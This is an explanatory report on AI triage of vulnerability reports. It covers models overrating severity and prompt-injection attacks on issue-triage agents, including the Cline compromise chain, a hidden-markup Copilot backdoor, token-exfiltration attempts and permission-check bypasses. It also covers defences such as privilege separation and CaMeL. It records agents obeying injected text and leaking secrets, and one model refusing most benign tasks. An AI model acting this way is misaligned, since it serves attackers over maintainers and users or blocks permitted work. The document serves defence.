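curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rejects CVSS as a broken system and uses four levels described in words. A low flaw is very hard or unlikely to trigger, perhaps because it depends on rare options or exact timing. A medium flaw is easier to trigger but usually needs something else to go wrong before it becomes serious. A high flaw is serious by itself and not hard to exploit. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker without a login take over a system easily, with a common configuration on a popular platform and no action by the user.

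The two methods can give very different results. If a malicious server can crash a program that connects to it, the flaw's CVSS score is 6.5 when a user has to start the connection and 7.5 when nobody does. curl would probably not call such a crash a vulnerability because, according to its policy, a malicious server can already stall a transfer or send endless data, and applications should be able to cope with a crash. In December 2024, CISA gave a score of 9.1, or critical, to a flaw that curl had rated low (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 20 December 2024).

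curl's levels depend on people who know how others use the software, so an outsider can't easily reproduce them. But CVSS isn't fully reproducible either. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite an experiment in which 68 percent of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again.

### The test on 240 bounty reports

*Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested how well language models rate severity from full reports. It used 240 public reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software, for which the vendor and the reporter had agreed on all eight metrics. The agreed severity was critical for 43 reports, high for 77, medium for 94, low for 25 and none for one.

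The eight models ranged from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to small ones that a company could run itself to avoid sending unpublished flaws to an outside service. The researchers tried a plain request for a score, a request to reason through the metrics, a worked example, and the last two combined. They also trained four small models further (fine-tuning) on 4,041 other reports.

| Method | Reports given the right level |
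|---|---|
| Always answer "medium" | 39.17% |
| Older statistical model based on word counts | 42.92% |
| Best prompt | 49.58% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 56.25% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six points. The last one is also biased upward, because the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports. Better prompting had little effect on the large models. GPT-4o, for example, scored between 45 and 50 percent with each of the four prompts.

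Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45 percent of the reports, and the worst overrated 91 percent. These figures count any score above the agreed one, however small the difference. One combination also underrated almost 48 percent, so not every combination was clearly biased upward. The bias is clearer among minor flaws. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

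### The reporter's story and the scoring rules

Feng and colleagues argue that models follow the story a reporter tells when they should follow the definitions in CVSS. They describe three mistakes:

- Models treat possible harm as demonstrated harm. One report showed that an attacker could overwrite files and mentioned that this could be used to plant login keys. The agreed rating for confidentiality was none, but every model that gave a usable answer chose high.
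- Models treat serious harm as a change of scope. The CVSS specification gives the example of a Microsoft Word flaw that compromises all of a computer's system files. The scope is unchanged, because Word and those files are under the same authority. All eight models answered "changed".
- Models treat missing information as the worst case. They often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated it higher.

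The researchers found these patterns by studying four reports, three chosen at random and the one with no severity. They compared the models' explanations with the agreed ratings, asked follow-up questions, and read DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They used the Word example to test the second mistake separately. Nobody has counted the mistakes across all 240 reports, so the study shows that they happen but not how much of the overrating they cause. The third is not always a mistake, since FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* assumes a reasonable worst-case impact.

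Feng and colleagues also had a model rewrite their four example reports to put observed effects, the reporter's claims and unknown facts in separate fields. One report described a website that let users change an account's email address without entering the password. Claude Opus 5.5 scored the flaw 6.1 when given the original report, reasoning that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, which the reporter had never claimed. It scored the flaw 4.2 when given the rewritten version.

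Whether that was an improvement depends on whose rating is right. NVD had scored the flaw 3.5, but the vendor and reporter on Huntr had agreed on 8.1. By the main test's standard, 6.1 was already too low and the rewrite made it worse. The NVD and Huntr ratings disagreed on three of the four reports, so some of the models' errors on the 240 reports may be defensible ratings. Nobody knows how accurate an expert would be on the same test.

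### Higher accuracy on short descriptions

Models seem to do much better on the short descriptions in the CVE catalogue. Jafarikhah and colleagues tested six models on more than 31,000 of them, with a median length of 271 characters. GPT-5 did best, with an average accuracy of 79 percent across the eight metrics, compared with 57 percent for always choosing the most common value. If errors on the metrics were independent, GPT-5 would get all eight right about 15 percent of the time. Errors tend to occur together, so the real share is probably higher.

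Dixit, Dong and Li (2026) offer a fairer comparison in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*. They fine-tuned a small model on CVE descriptions from 2022 and 2023. It gave the right severity level for 69.9 percent of 36,325 descriptions from 2024, well above the 56.25 percent on Huntr.

Part of the gap probably comes from the text. CVE descriptions are short, are usually written after the main facts are settled, and have no section arguing for a reward. But training matters too. Without fine-tuning, the same small model got only 20.8 percent of severity levels right in a sample of 2,000 descriptions. That is no better than the small models on Huntr, which scored between 13 and 37 percent with the plainest prompt.

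Fine-tuning also does not remove the upward bias in severity ratings. The fine-tuned model rated 7,568 flaws critical, while NVD listed only 4,800 as critical, and the model correctly identified only 11 percent of the low-severity flaws.

### Newer models and maintainers' ratings

Most of the models tested on Huntr date from 2024 or earlier. Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws, provides evidence about a newer one. People, mostly at outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6 percent of these were real flaws, but only 62.4 percent deserved a high or critical rating.

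Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3 percent high or critical.

Among 27 findings with CVE identifiers, Mythos overrated 13 and underrated one, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Only one of the eight findings it rated critical kept that rating. Mythos rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which runs automated workflows, as critical because an attacker could control other customers' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because the attacker would first need a privileged internal credential.

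A more favourable figure also comes from Anthropic, which WaveSpeedAI quotes as finding that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports. The contractors may have judged the flaws from much the same information as the model, while maintainers also know how people install and protect the software. The two groups also rated different findings, so the figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

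Anthropic's OSS-Scanner overrated most of the 45 findings it sent to curl in November 2026, even though it rated 44 of them low. That rating left little room to exaggerate their severity, but the scanner was wrong to call most of them vulnerabilities at all. The curl project agreed about only five and judged most of the rest to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg notes that Anthropic's email listed 23 ordinary bugs separately, so the scanner distinguished bugs from vulnerabilities but used a looser definition of a vulnerability than the curl project.

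### How inflation changes the queue

If a model adds the same amount to every score, the order stays the same until scores reach the maximum of 10. Uniform inflation is harmful when a team sorts by level rather than by score. The table shows what would happen to the 240 Huntr reports if every report below critical moved up one level.

| Level | Agreed ratings | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 43 | 120 |
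| High | 77 | 94 |
| Medium | 94 | 25 |
| Low | 25 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 |

Before inflation, a team with time for 43 reports could have handled every critical one. After inflation, the 43 truly critical reports are mixed with 77 less serious ones under the same label. If the team picks 43 of the 120 at random, it will handle only about 15 of the truly critical ones.

Uneven inflation also changes the order of the scores, and a reporter can cause it on purpose. Suppose two people report the file-overwriting flaw from the worked example. One describes only what the attack did, and the model scores that report 6.5. The other adds that the flaw "could" expose all the data on the server, and the model scores that report 8.1.

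Leaving out a detail can raise the score even more. A flaw that lets an administrator read and alter all of a system's data over the network scores 6.5. If the reporter doesn't mention the administrator's login and the model assumes that none is needed, the score becomes 9.1. Neither tactic hides an instruction in the text, so a filter for prompt injection wouldn't catch either. Feng and colleagues didn't test deliberately slanted reports, but the mistakes they describe would give such reports higher scores, and many bounties pay more for higher severity.

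### Scoring from evidence

A simple way to avoid arithmetic errors is to have the model choose the eight metrics and let ordinary software calculate the score, though this does not correct a wrongly chosen metric. Feng and colleagues found that both DeepSeek-R1 and the largest Llama model gave a score of 9.8 to a set of metrics that should score 10.0. In Dixit and colleagues' sample, calculating the score from the untrained model's own metrics raised its accuracy on severity levels from 20.8 to 43.5 percent.

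To improve how a model scores each metric, a team can require it to cite evidence from the report. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (Pan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on public GitHub reports of known vulnerabilities. The system takes one metric at a time, picks out relevant phrases, explains what they imply and then chooses a value. It achieved an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.67 for severity, compared with 0.57 for a version trained to answer directly. However, asking models to reason step by step without training them for the task brought no consistent benefit, so a team can't expect the same gain from a prompt alone.

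Pan and colleagues also gave the system's answers and evidence to eight security practitioners. The practitioners chose the official value in only 12 of the 36 cases where the system was wrong. In 18 of the other 24, the public information was insufficient or the official value was itself doubtful. All the practitioners saw the system's evidence, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it.

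### Hiding ratings and comparing reports

A team can also hide the reporter's severity rating from the model, though none of these studies tested that change by itself. It would probably help less than separating claims from observed effects, because the model can still read a dramatic account of what the flaw might do. The only evidence for that separation is the trial on four reports.

A model could compare two reports at a time and pick the more urgent one, instead of scoring each report alone. Placing a new report in a sorted queue of 100 would take about seven comparisons, each of which halves the range of possible positions. If the model overrates every report equally, the error cancels out. But exaggeration by only one of the two reporters doesn't cancel out, so comparisons still need evidence for each claim.

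This research has not tested severity comparisons. The closest result is from Pan and colleagues, whose model was better at judging which past vulnerabilities were relevant to a new one when it rated them together rather than one by one.

### Which ratings need a person

Feng and colleagues suggest sending a person any high or critical rating that depends on a chain of further attacks, a change of scope or missing information, but they haven't tested this rule. In their small trial, they let two models mark metrics as undetermined. Both models marked the attack vector and the required privileges this way in all three reports about code libraries. With the rewritten reports, the weaker model marked 26 of 32 metrics as undetermined. A team that sent every such case to a person would save little time.

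Disagreement between models is another possible signal, but models often make the same mistake. In Jafarikhah and colleagues' test, all six models chose the wrong availability value for 28.7 percent of the flaws. Combining their answers raised average accuracy by only about one point over GPT-5 alone.

Low ratings need some human checks too. If people reviewed only high ratings, they would miss a serious flaw that the model underrates or that someone has deliberately played down. Minor flaws can also combine into a serious one. Epoch AI reports that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, which tested Mythos Preview, both found that it could combine low-severity bugs into high-severity attacks. A queue that rates each bug separately would leave all of those bugs near the bottom.

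## Instructions hidden in reports and what they have done

A slanted report can mislead a triage model about how serious a flaw is, but a report that contains a prompt injection tries to give the model instructions. If the model can run commands, or works on a machine that stores passwords, the attacker can gain much more than a wrong rating.

Most of the public evidence comes from GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue on a public project. Many projects now have an AI agent that reads each new issue.

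### Where the text can sit

Even a short issue title can be dangerous, because some projects paste it directly into the agent's instructions. The issue body has room for more text, and an attacker can also put text in an attachment, such as a log file or the comments in a reproducer. If the agent can open web pages, the attacker can link to a page they control and change it after sending the report.

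Some of this text is invisible to a maintainer but can be read by the maintainer's agent. GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code, but an agent that receives the raw text of an issue reads them. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) lists other hiding places, including invisible Unicode characters and formulas in the same colour as the background.

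Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes), mostly from 2026, for hidden text. They found some in 4.9 million, nearly all of it harmless, such as notes to human editors. They used language models to narrow these down to 5,251, which they checked by hand. In 2,281, the hidden text was addressed to AI agents, usually because a project was coordinating its own agents. Only 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched.

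That count leaves out injections in visible text, tests that their senders had declared, and private reports on platforms such as HackerOne, so it is weak evidence of how often security teams receive injections.

Searching for suspicious phrases would not have worked. When Nakibly and Babo tried it on one month of GitHub data, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms. Of those, 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted an injection, which honest reports about AI products sometimes have to do.

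### What the text aims at

Some injected instructions direct the model to close a report, accept it or change its severity. These attacks can work even if the model has no access to tools, so a model that only writes recommendations is also exposed.

Other injections are meant to steal secrets, such as the access tokens that let a program act under someone's account. The attacker still needs a way to get the secret out, such as a public reply, a log or a web request. An injection can also make the agent misuse its own tools, for example to edit issues or insert code.

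Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets and 16 tried to make the agent do a job for the attacker. Eleven of the 16 came from one account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own projects. The issue contained instructions for any visiting agent to follow the account and star its projects before fixing the bug.

Seventeen of the 43 addressed an issue-triage agent. Nine named the target agent's tools or output fields, which appear only in the project's configuration files, so the attackers must have read those first. One, from July 2026, looked like an ordinary bug report for Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line AI tool. In a hidden comment, the attacker addressed the agent that looks for duplicate issues, invented a "maintenance" mode, and told the agent to copy its access token, in encoded form, into a variable whose name resembled the agent's normal output. The encoding would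 have stopped GitHub from masking the token in its logs.

### From an issue title to Cline's releases

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with millions of users. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort and answer new issues. Whenever anyone opened an issue, a GitHub Actions workflow (an automated job on GitHub) started Claude Opus 4.5 and inserted the issue's title into the model's instructions. Claude could run commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

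The workflow did not seem to put much at risk. It could read Cline's code and edit issues but could not change the code, and the only secret directly within reach was the key that paid for Claude. The security researcher Adnan Khan, in *Clinejection*, described how an attacker could still get from there to Cline's releases:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper package. The package's installation script runs the attacker's commands, and Claude has no chance to inspect them first.
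2. The commands flood the project's cache, where GitHub Actions stores files to speed up later jobs. A workflow like this one can't overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes.
3. The commands save malicious files under the names of the deleted entries.
4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a second workflow publishes Cline's nightly test version. It loads the malicious files, which steal its publishing credentials.
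5. The attacker publishes a normal release with those credentials. This works because Cline used the same publisher identity in two stores for editor extensions, and the same package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, for both nightly and normal versions.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's project, and Claude ran the installation in every attempt. For the remaining steps, he relied on Cline's configuration and on his earlier research into cache attacks, for which he had published a tool called Cacheract. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he later stressed that he had done no overt testing on Cline's own repository.

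He privately reported the flaw in Cline's automated triage of public issues on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company. After getting no substantive answer, he published his findings on 9 February, 39 days after his first report. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that the team did not deal with the report until then, and that it removed the workflows within 30 minutes of his post.

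### What the later attacker did

Someone else had already found Khan's tests. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted Cline issue from a public archive. An account named "glthub-actions", with a lowercase L in place of the first "i", had opened it on 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post. The issue's title contained an injection copied from Khan's test project, which was public at the time. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Bargury couldn't recover the script that the installation would have downloaded, so exactly what it did is unknown.

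Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in a way that Khan associated with Cacheract. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him, claiming to have working credentials for npm and one of the editor stores. Khan warned Cline, which told him the next day that it had replaced all its credentials, but it had deleted the wrong npm token. The team had checked npm's management page, which did not list the stolen token and showed no others as active.

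On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an added line that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token.

The security company StepSecurity estimated that there were roughly 4,000 downloads in those eight hours (The Hacker News, 2026). Automated builds and repeat installations can inflate download counts, so the number of affected machines may be lower than the title of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) suggests. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the package did not start OpenClaw's background service. But whoever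 held the token could have published malware instead.

The injected issue, the failed jobs and the unauthorised package are all documented, but the link between them to one person is an inference. Bargury attributes all three to the same person with high confidence. He thinks the account belonged to a bug bounty hunter, partly because it had also probed a test project that belongs to the software company New Relic and invites such attempts. Khan called the triage workflow the most obvious way in but did not consider this proven. Cline refers to the package's publisher only as a third party.

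One change at any of these points would have broken the chain.

| Link | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| Any stranger could start the agent | Keep the default setting, which admits only people who can edit the project |
| Claude ran a stranger's installation script | Remove the tool for running commands |
| The triage job's files reached the release job | Load no cached files in release jobs |
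| Nightly credentials could publish normal releases | Publish nightly versions under a separate name and account |
| The stolen token still worked on 17 February | Revoke the right token |

Using separate credentials for nightly releases would have protected users of normal releases, but not people who installed the nightly version. Answering Khan's report before 28 January would have prevented the whole incident.

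### A feature request with a hidden half

The security company Trail of Bits had demonstrated a similar danger in August 2025, using text that maintainers could not see. Its *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes an attack on GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues that a maintainer assigns to it. The company built a small web application for the demonstration and filed an issue asking for Spanish and French versions.

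The issue also contained text inside HTML tags meant for pictures. A maintainer would see nothing unusual, but Copilot received a fake conversation in which a user asked for an extra "security" script and the assistant agreed to run it without mentioning it. Copilot added the translations and ran the script, which changed a download address in the project's lock file, a long, machine-written list of the outside code a program uses. The resulting pull request contained a backdoor that would let an attacker run commands on the server.

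Trail of Bits' demonstration showed that Copilot would follow the hidden text without mentioning it. Cline's agent started automatically, but this attack needs a maintainer to assign the issue to Copilot and then accept its code. Trail of Bits argued that programmers rarely read changes to lock files, but the demonstration didn't test that claim because the company played both attacker and maintainer.

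The company looked for markup that would get through and chose picture tags, because GitHub already removed HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot. Removing one kind of hidden text doesn't stop an attacker who tries others.

### A permission check that trusted every bot

Cline's workflow used Claude Code GitHub Actions, Anthropic's package for running Claude in GitHub workflows. By default, the package checks that whoever starts it can edit the project. RyotaK (2026), in *Poisoning Claude Code*, found that this check also let through any account whose name ended in "[bot]". The check relied on a project's administrators having installed every such bot, but anyone can create a bot on GitHub and use it to open issues on any public project.

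RyotaK, a researcher at GMO Flatt Security, demonstrated such an attack on Anthropic's own triage workflow. The text of an issue imitated an error message with recovery instructions, and Claude followed them. It then read the secrets available to its own process and wrote them into the public issue. An attacker could use those secrets to obtain a token that allowed changes to the project's code. The repository for Anthropic's package ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the package and reached every project that used it.

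RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. The company rated the problems he reported 7.8 out of 10 and paid him $4,800 in total.

He also found that Anthropic's example triage workflow used the same setting as Cline's, which let any user start Claude. Many projects had copied the example. Claude's summary of its work appeared on a public page, and an injection could get Claude to include a token for editing issues. The attacker could then wait for a trusted person to write an issue that called Claude, and use the token to change the text before Claude read it. Anthropic has since turned off the public summary by default and made the package ignore issues and comments edited after the workflow starts.

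The company CodeAnt AI later found another mismatch between a permission and the text it was meant to cover. A workflow can start when someone adds a label to an issue, and the package is supposed to ignore comments written after that moment. Version 1.0.185 checked the permissions of the person whose label started the workflow, but it took the cut-off time from the newest label of the same name, even if someone else had added it. Comments written after the approval could therefore reach Claude. Anthropic rated this flaw 7.5.

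RyotaK says he has reported around 50 ways to get past Claude Code's permission system, and he advises against letting strangers start the package at all.

### How often fixed text works

These cases show that injection can work, but they are a poor guide to how often it works, because people write about the attacks that succeed.

Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 attacks on five models, each acting as the targeted agent. One small, fast model followed the injected instructions in 19 percent of the attacks, or about eight, and the other four models followed them in none. After the researchers removed HTML comments from the issues, the small model followed them in none either.

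*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a more controlled test on a related task. In a simulated company network, a model read alerts about suspicious activity and decided whether a human analyst should see them. Wrongly closing an alert is the same kind of error as missing a vulnerability report.

Canale inserted fixed instruction-like strings, such as requests to classify the activity as harmless, into fields that an attacker could write, and compared each case with an identical one without them. When he put the strings in half of the writable fields, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, saw them in 13 cases and Gemini 4 saw them in seven. Neither model closed a case because of them. He then put strings in every writable field in the records of the attack itself. These led Flash-Lite to close one case wrongly, but also to leave open three that it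 had closed without them. Gemini 4 again closed no cases because of them.

The counts are too small to show that the strings are harmless, and Canale himself calls fixed strings "a weak test". If the true success rate were 20 percent, 13 attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, and seven would all fail about 21 percent of the time. The single wrong closure may also be due to chance, since about 10 percent of verdicts changed anyway.

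### Attackers who adapt

Canale then used a language model as the attacker. It wrote text for the fields an attacker would control, received only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. The table leaves out cases that the triage model had closed without any added text.

| Triage model | Cases attacked | Closed after one attempt | Closed after all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 27 | 22% | 56%, after up to eight |
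| Gemini 4 | 24 | 17% | 17%, after up to four |

If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If attempts were independent, a first-attempt success rate of 22 percent would rise to 86 percent after eight attempts, and 17 percent would rise to about 53 percent after four. The measured rates are much lower, so some cases were easy to manipulate, while repeated attempts failed on others. A stronger attacker might have done better, since Canale used a small model with a limited budget.

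The texts that worked were plausible cover stories, such as a claim that another team had authorised the activity. Like the slanted severity claims described earlier, they gave the model no instructions.

Tests of prompt injection also show that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes how, in autumn 2025, researchers tested twelve popular defences that had stopped almost all fixed attacks. Attackers who used a language model to vary their text succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Siren, an openly available attacker of this kind, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models, which could mean that the models had improved or that Siren is weak. The paper therefore introduces a new attacker, a group of agents that share notes as they search for text that works, and finds that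 more capable models cooperate better in this way.

Broader benchmarks suggest that current models still follow a substantial share of injected instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a language model judge counted 19.6 percent of attempts against undefended agents as successful, and an automatic check counted 15.4 percent. Both figures are averages over models as different as Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, and GPT-5.4.

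Where an agent finds injected instructions can matter as much as the model. In *LivePI* (2026), injections in group chats succeeded against every model tested, while those in emails succeeded between 2 and 20 percent of the time. Injections in Gists (short files shared on GitHub) never succeeded against four of the models but succeeded 20 percent of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A team can't safely apply a success rate measured on emails to its own queue of reports.

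An attacker can also practise on a copy of an open-source project without the target's knowledge, because such projects usually publish their triage workflow, including the model, instructions and tools. Bargury's timeline lists nine test issues in Khan's copy of Cline, containing several versions of the injection. The later attacker could study those tests before opening any issue on the real project.

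## Limiting what a manipulated triage model can do

A triage model reads text from strangers, so a team should assume that some report will eventually mislead it. David C advises designers to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use. If the team can't accept the answer, it shouldn't give the model those tools. He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who reports a flaw can't change the project's code or read other people's private reports, so under this rule the model can't do either while it processes the stranger's report.

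### Making the model harder to fool

Hidden instructions work partly because the maintainer and the model see different text. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for running AI agents on a project's issues and code, cleans each issue before an agent reads it. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the system puts HTML tags in parentheses, which turns a hidden comment into ordinary text. It also replaces look-alike characters and blanks out links to unapproved sites. A maintainer who opens the issue in a browser still can't see the comment, so a team should show maintainers the cleaned copy too.

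Cleaning can damage a vulnerability report. A report of cross-site scripting may depend on an HTML script tag, which stops working when parentheses replace its angle brackets. The team therefore has to keep the original report for testing.

Cleaning also doesn't stop an attack that looks like a normal request. Microsoft (2026) found one such attack in an issue on a copy of a large documentation project. Its author presented it as a request for "diagnostic telemetry" and told the project's bot to find a certain heading, add a line of HTML to the file and open a pull request. The bot did so. If a maintainer had merged the change, the line would have stolen login tokens from the site's visitors.

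A team can mark the report as untrusted by putting it inside tags, encoding it, or repeating the operator's instructions after it. Microsoft also suggests telling the model its one task and every place where strangers can write. These measures add a few tokens and block simple attacks, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the report.

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, and a team can benefit just by choosing a newer model. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 injected tasks on each of five models with no other defence. The attacks succeeded 36 percent of the time against GPT-4.1, 25 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that stronger attacks might still work on GPT-5.5.

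A cautious model may also refuse legitimate work. Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, which contained no injection. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the test environment with attacks. Vulnerability reports often contain attack code, so a team should check how often its model refuses to read them, because a refused report goes unread unless a person takes over.

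An injection detector is a separate program, often a small model, that looks for attacks before the triage model reads the report. It needs a very low rate of false alarms because attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 reports contain an injection, and the detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 109 reports, 100 of them wrongly. Many of those 100 will be honest reports that quote an injection as evidence, so the team should send flagged reports to a person rather than close them.

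Detectors also take computing time. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defences, of which 33 need extra computation and 18 rely heavily on another language model. Adaptive testing has shown that attackers who keep rewriting their text can get past most filter-based defences.

### Limiting what the model can reach

The surest way to stop a model from misusing a tool is to remove the tool. The attack on Cline, for example, needed a triage agent that could run commands. Sometimes a narrower tool is enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the standard command for finding files can also run code on the files it finds, and suggests a replacement that only searches. A model without tools is less useful because it can't follow a flaw through the code or try the reproducer.

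Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for deciding which tools are safe to combine. An AI workflow should never have all three of these abilities at once:

- Reading text from outsiders
- Reaching secrets or sensitive systems
- Changing anything or communicating with the outside

Triage always involves reading untrusted input. Private vulnerability reports are also secret, so a model that reads them shouldn't be able to post comments, send email or open web pages.

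Access to credentials needs similar limits. Anthropic had isolated the command tool in its package for GitHub workflows, but Microsoft found that the file-reading tool ran outside that protection. An injection could therefore make Claude read the project's Anthropic key from the machine's memory. Microsoft's test prompt called the task a "compliance review" and told Claude to leave out the key's first seven characters, so GitHub's scanner didn't recognize it. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 5 May 2026, six days after Microsoft reported it.

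GitHub's system keeps such keys away from the agent by having a separate program hold the key and forward the agent's requests to the model. An attacker who controls the agent might still run up the bill but can't steal the key. If an agent does need a credential, it should expire quickly. The token that Cline failed to revoke still worked a week after someone claimed to have it; a one-hour token would have expired by then. Short-lived credentials require a service that issues them automatically, which a small project may have to set up.

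An agent with read-only access can still leak secrets. In July 2026 the security company Noma disclosed that a single crafted issue on a public project could make GitHub Agentic Workflows reveal data from private ones (SiliconANGLE, *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories*, 2026). An agent that triages public issues should therefore have no access to private projects.

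Network isolation makes it harder to get stolen data out. GitHub's firewall allows an agent to contact only approved sites. But many coding agents break without full access to their machine, and some reproducers need to download other software first. A team can install what is needed in advance and then disconnect the machine.

Permissions are often too broad for the job. A workflow that only adds labels on GitHub needs permission to write to issues, which also lets it edit or close them. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains how the company avoids giving an agent this permission. The agent saves its proposed changes. After it finishes, ordinary software checks their type and number, removes secrets and unwanted links, and passes the rest to a job with write permission. For example, a project might allow at most three pull requests per run so that a manipulated agent can't flood the maintainers.

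The team should require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as publishing a private report or paying a reward. This takes time and works only if the person checks the action before approving it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. A maintainer who has to confirm every label will soon click without reading, so it is better to ask for approval only when a mistake would be permanent.

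### Separating the reader from the part that acts

Willison proposed a stricter arrangement in 2023, the dual-model pattern. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose a maintainer asks such a system to thank a reporter and mention the affected file:

1. The privileged model, which sees only the maintainer's request, asks the quarantined model for the file's name.
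2. The quarantined model reads the report and answers. Ordinary software stores the answer under the label FILE.
3. The privileged model writes "Thank you for reporting a problem in FILE" and asks the software to send it.
4. The software replaces FILE with the stored answer and sends the message.

An injection can't make this system use another tool, because the privileged model never reads the injected text. The injection can still change the stored answer, perhaps to an insult or a malicious link, which the software will send to the reporter.

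A quarantined model's answer can also contain a secret. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an email assistant's quarantined model can read the user's private notes. An injected email makes the model quote the notes, and the assistant sends the quotation in its reply. A quarantined model for triage should therefore read one report at a time, with no access to other private reports.

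The dual-model pattern works well when the privileged model doesn't need to know what the text says. Triage decisions depend on the content, so some information has to reach that model. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance. A single value of these types has no room for a new instruction, but a long series of numbers could spell out a message, so the paper also keeps lists of values short.

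One of their tests used an agent that fixes bugs described in GitHub issues. The quarantined model reads the issue and returns the type of bug, the expected size of the fix, and the numbers of the suspicious files and lines. Another model, which hasn't seen the issue, uses these to write three plans. A judge that has seen the issue picks the best plan but returns only its number. The privileged agent then writes the fix. Jacob and colleagues compared this design with an ordinary agent on 180 issues, and ran similar comparisons for shopping and scheduling.

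| Task | Completed without separation | Completed with separation | Attacks that worked without separation | Attacks that worked with separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

Separation did not reduce performance in shopping, where two scores from 0 to 10 gave the agent what it needed from each product review. In bug fixing, it reduced successful fixes by about a third because the agent lost the written explanation. Triage should lose less performance than bug fixing if the part that acts does nothing but label and sort reports, since that takes just a few fields. A system that also writes fixes would probably lose more.

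### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, extends the dual-model pattern. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before either model reads the untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model when the plan requires it. The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, it checks these records against the operator's rules. A triage team could write a rule that keeps anything taken from a private report out of public comments.

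Writing the plan in advance makes some tasks fail. The privileged model has to write the program that processes a tool's output without seeing that output, so the operator must describe each tool's output format. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even with such descriptions, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They used 112 tasks in which a main agent delegates work to four specialists, so the reduction may differ for a simple triage system.

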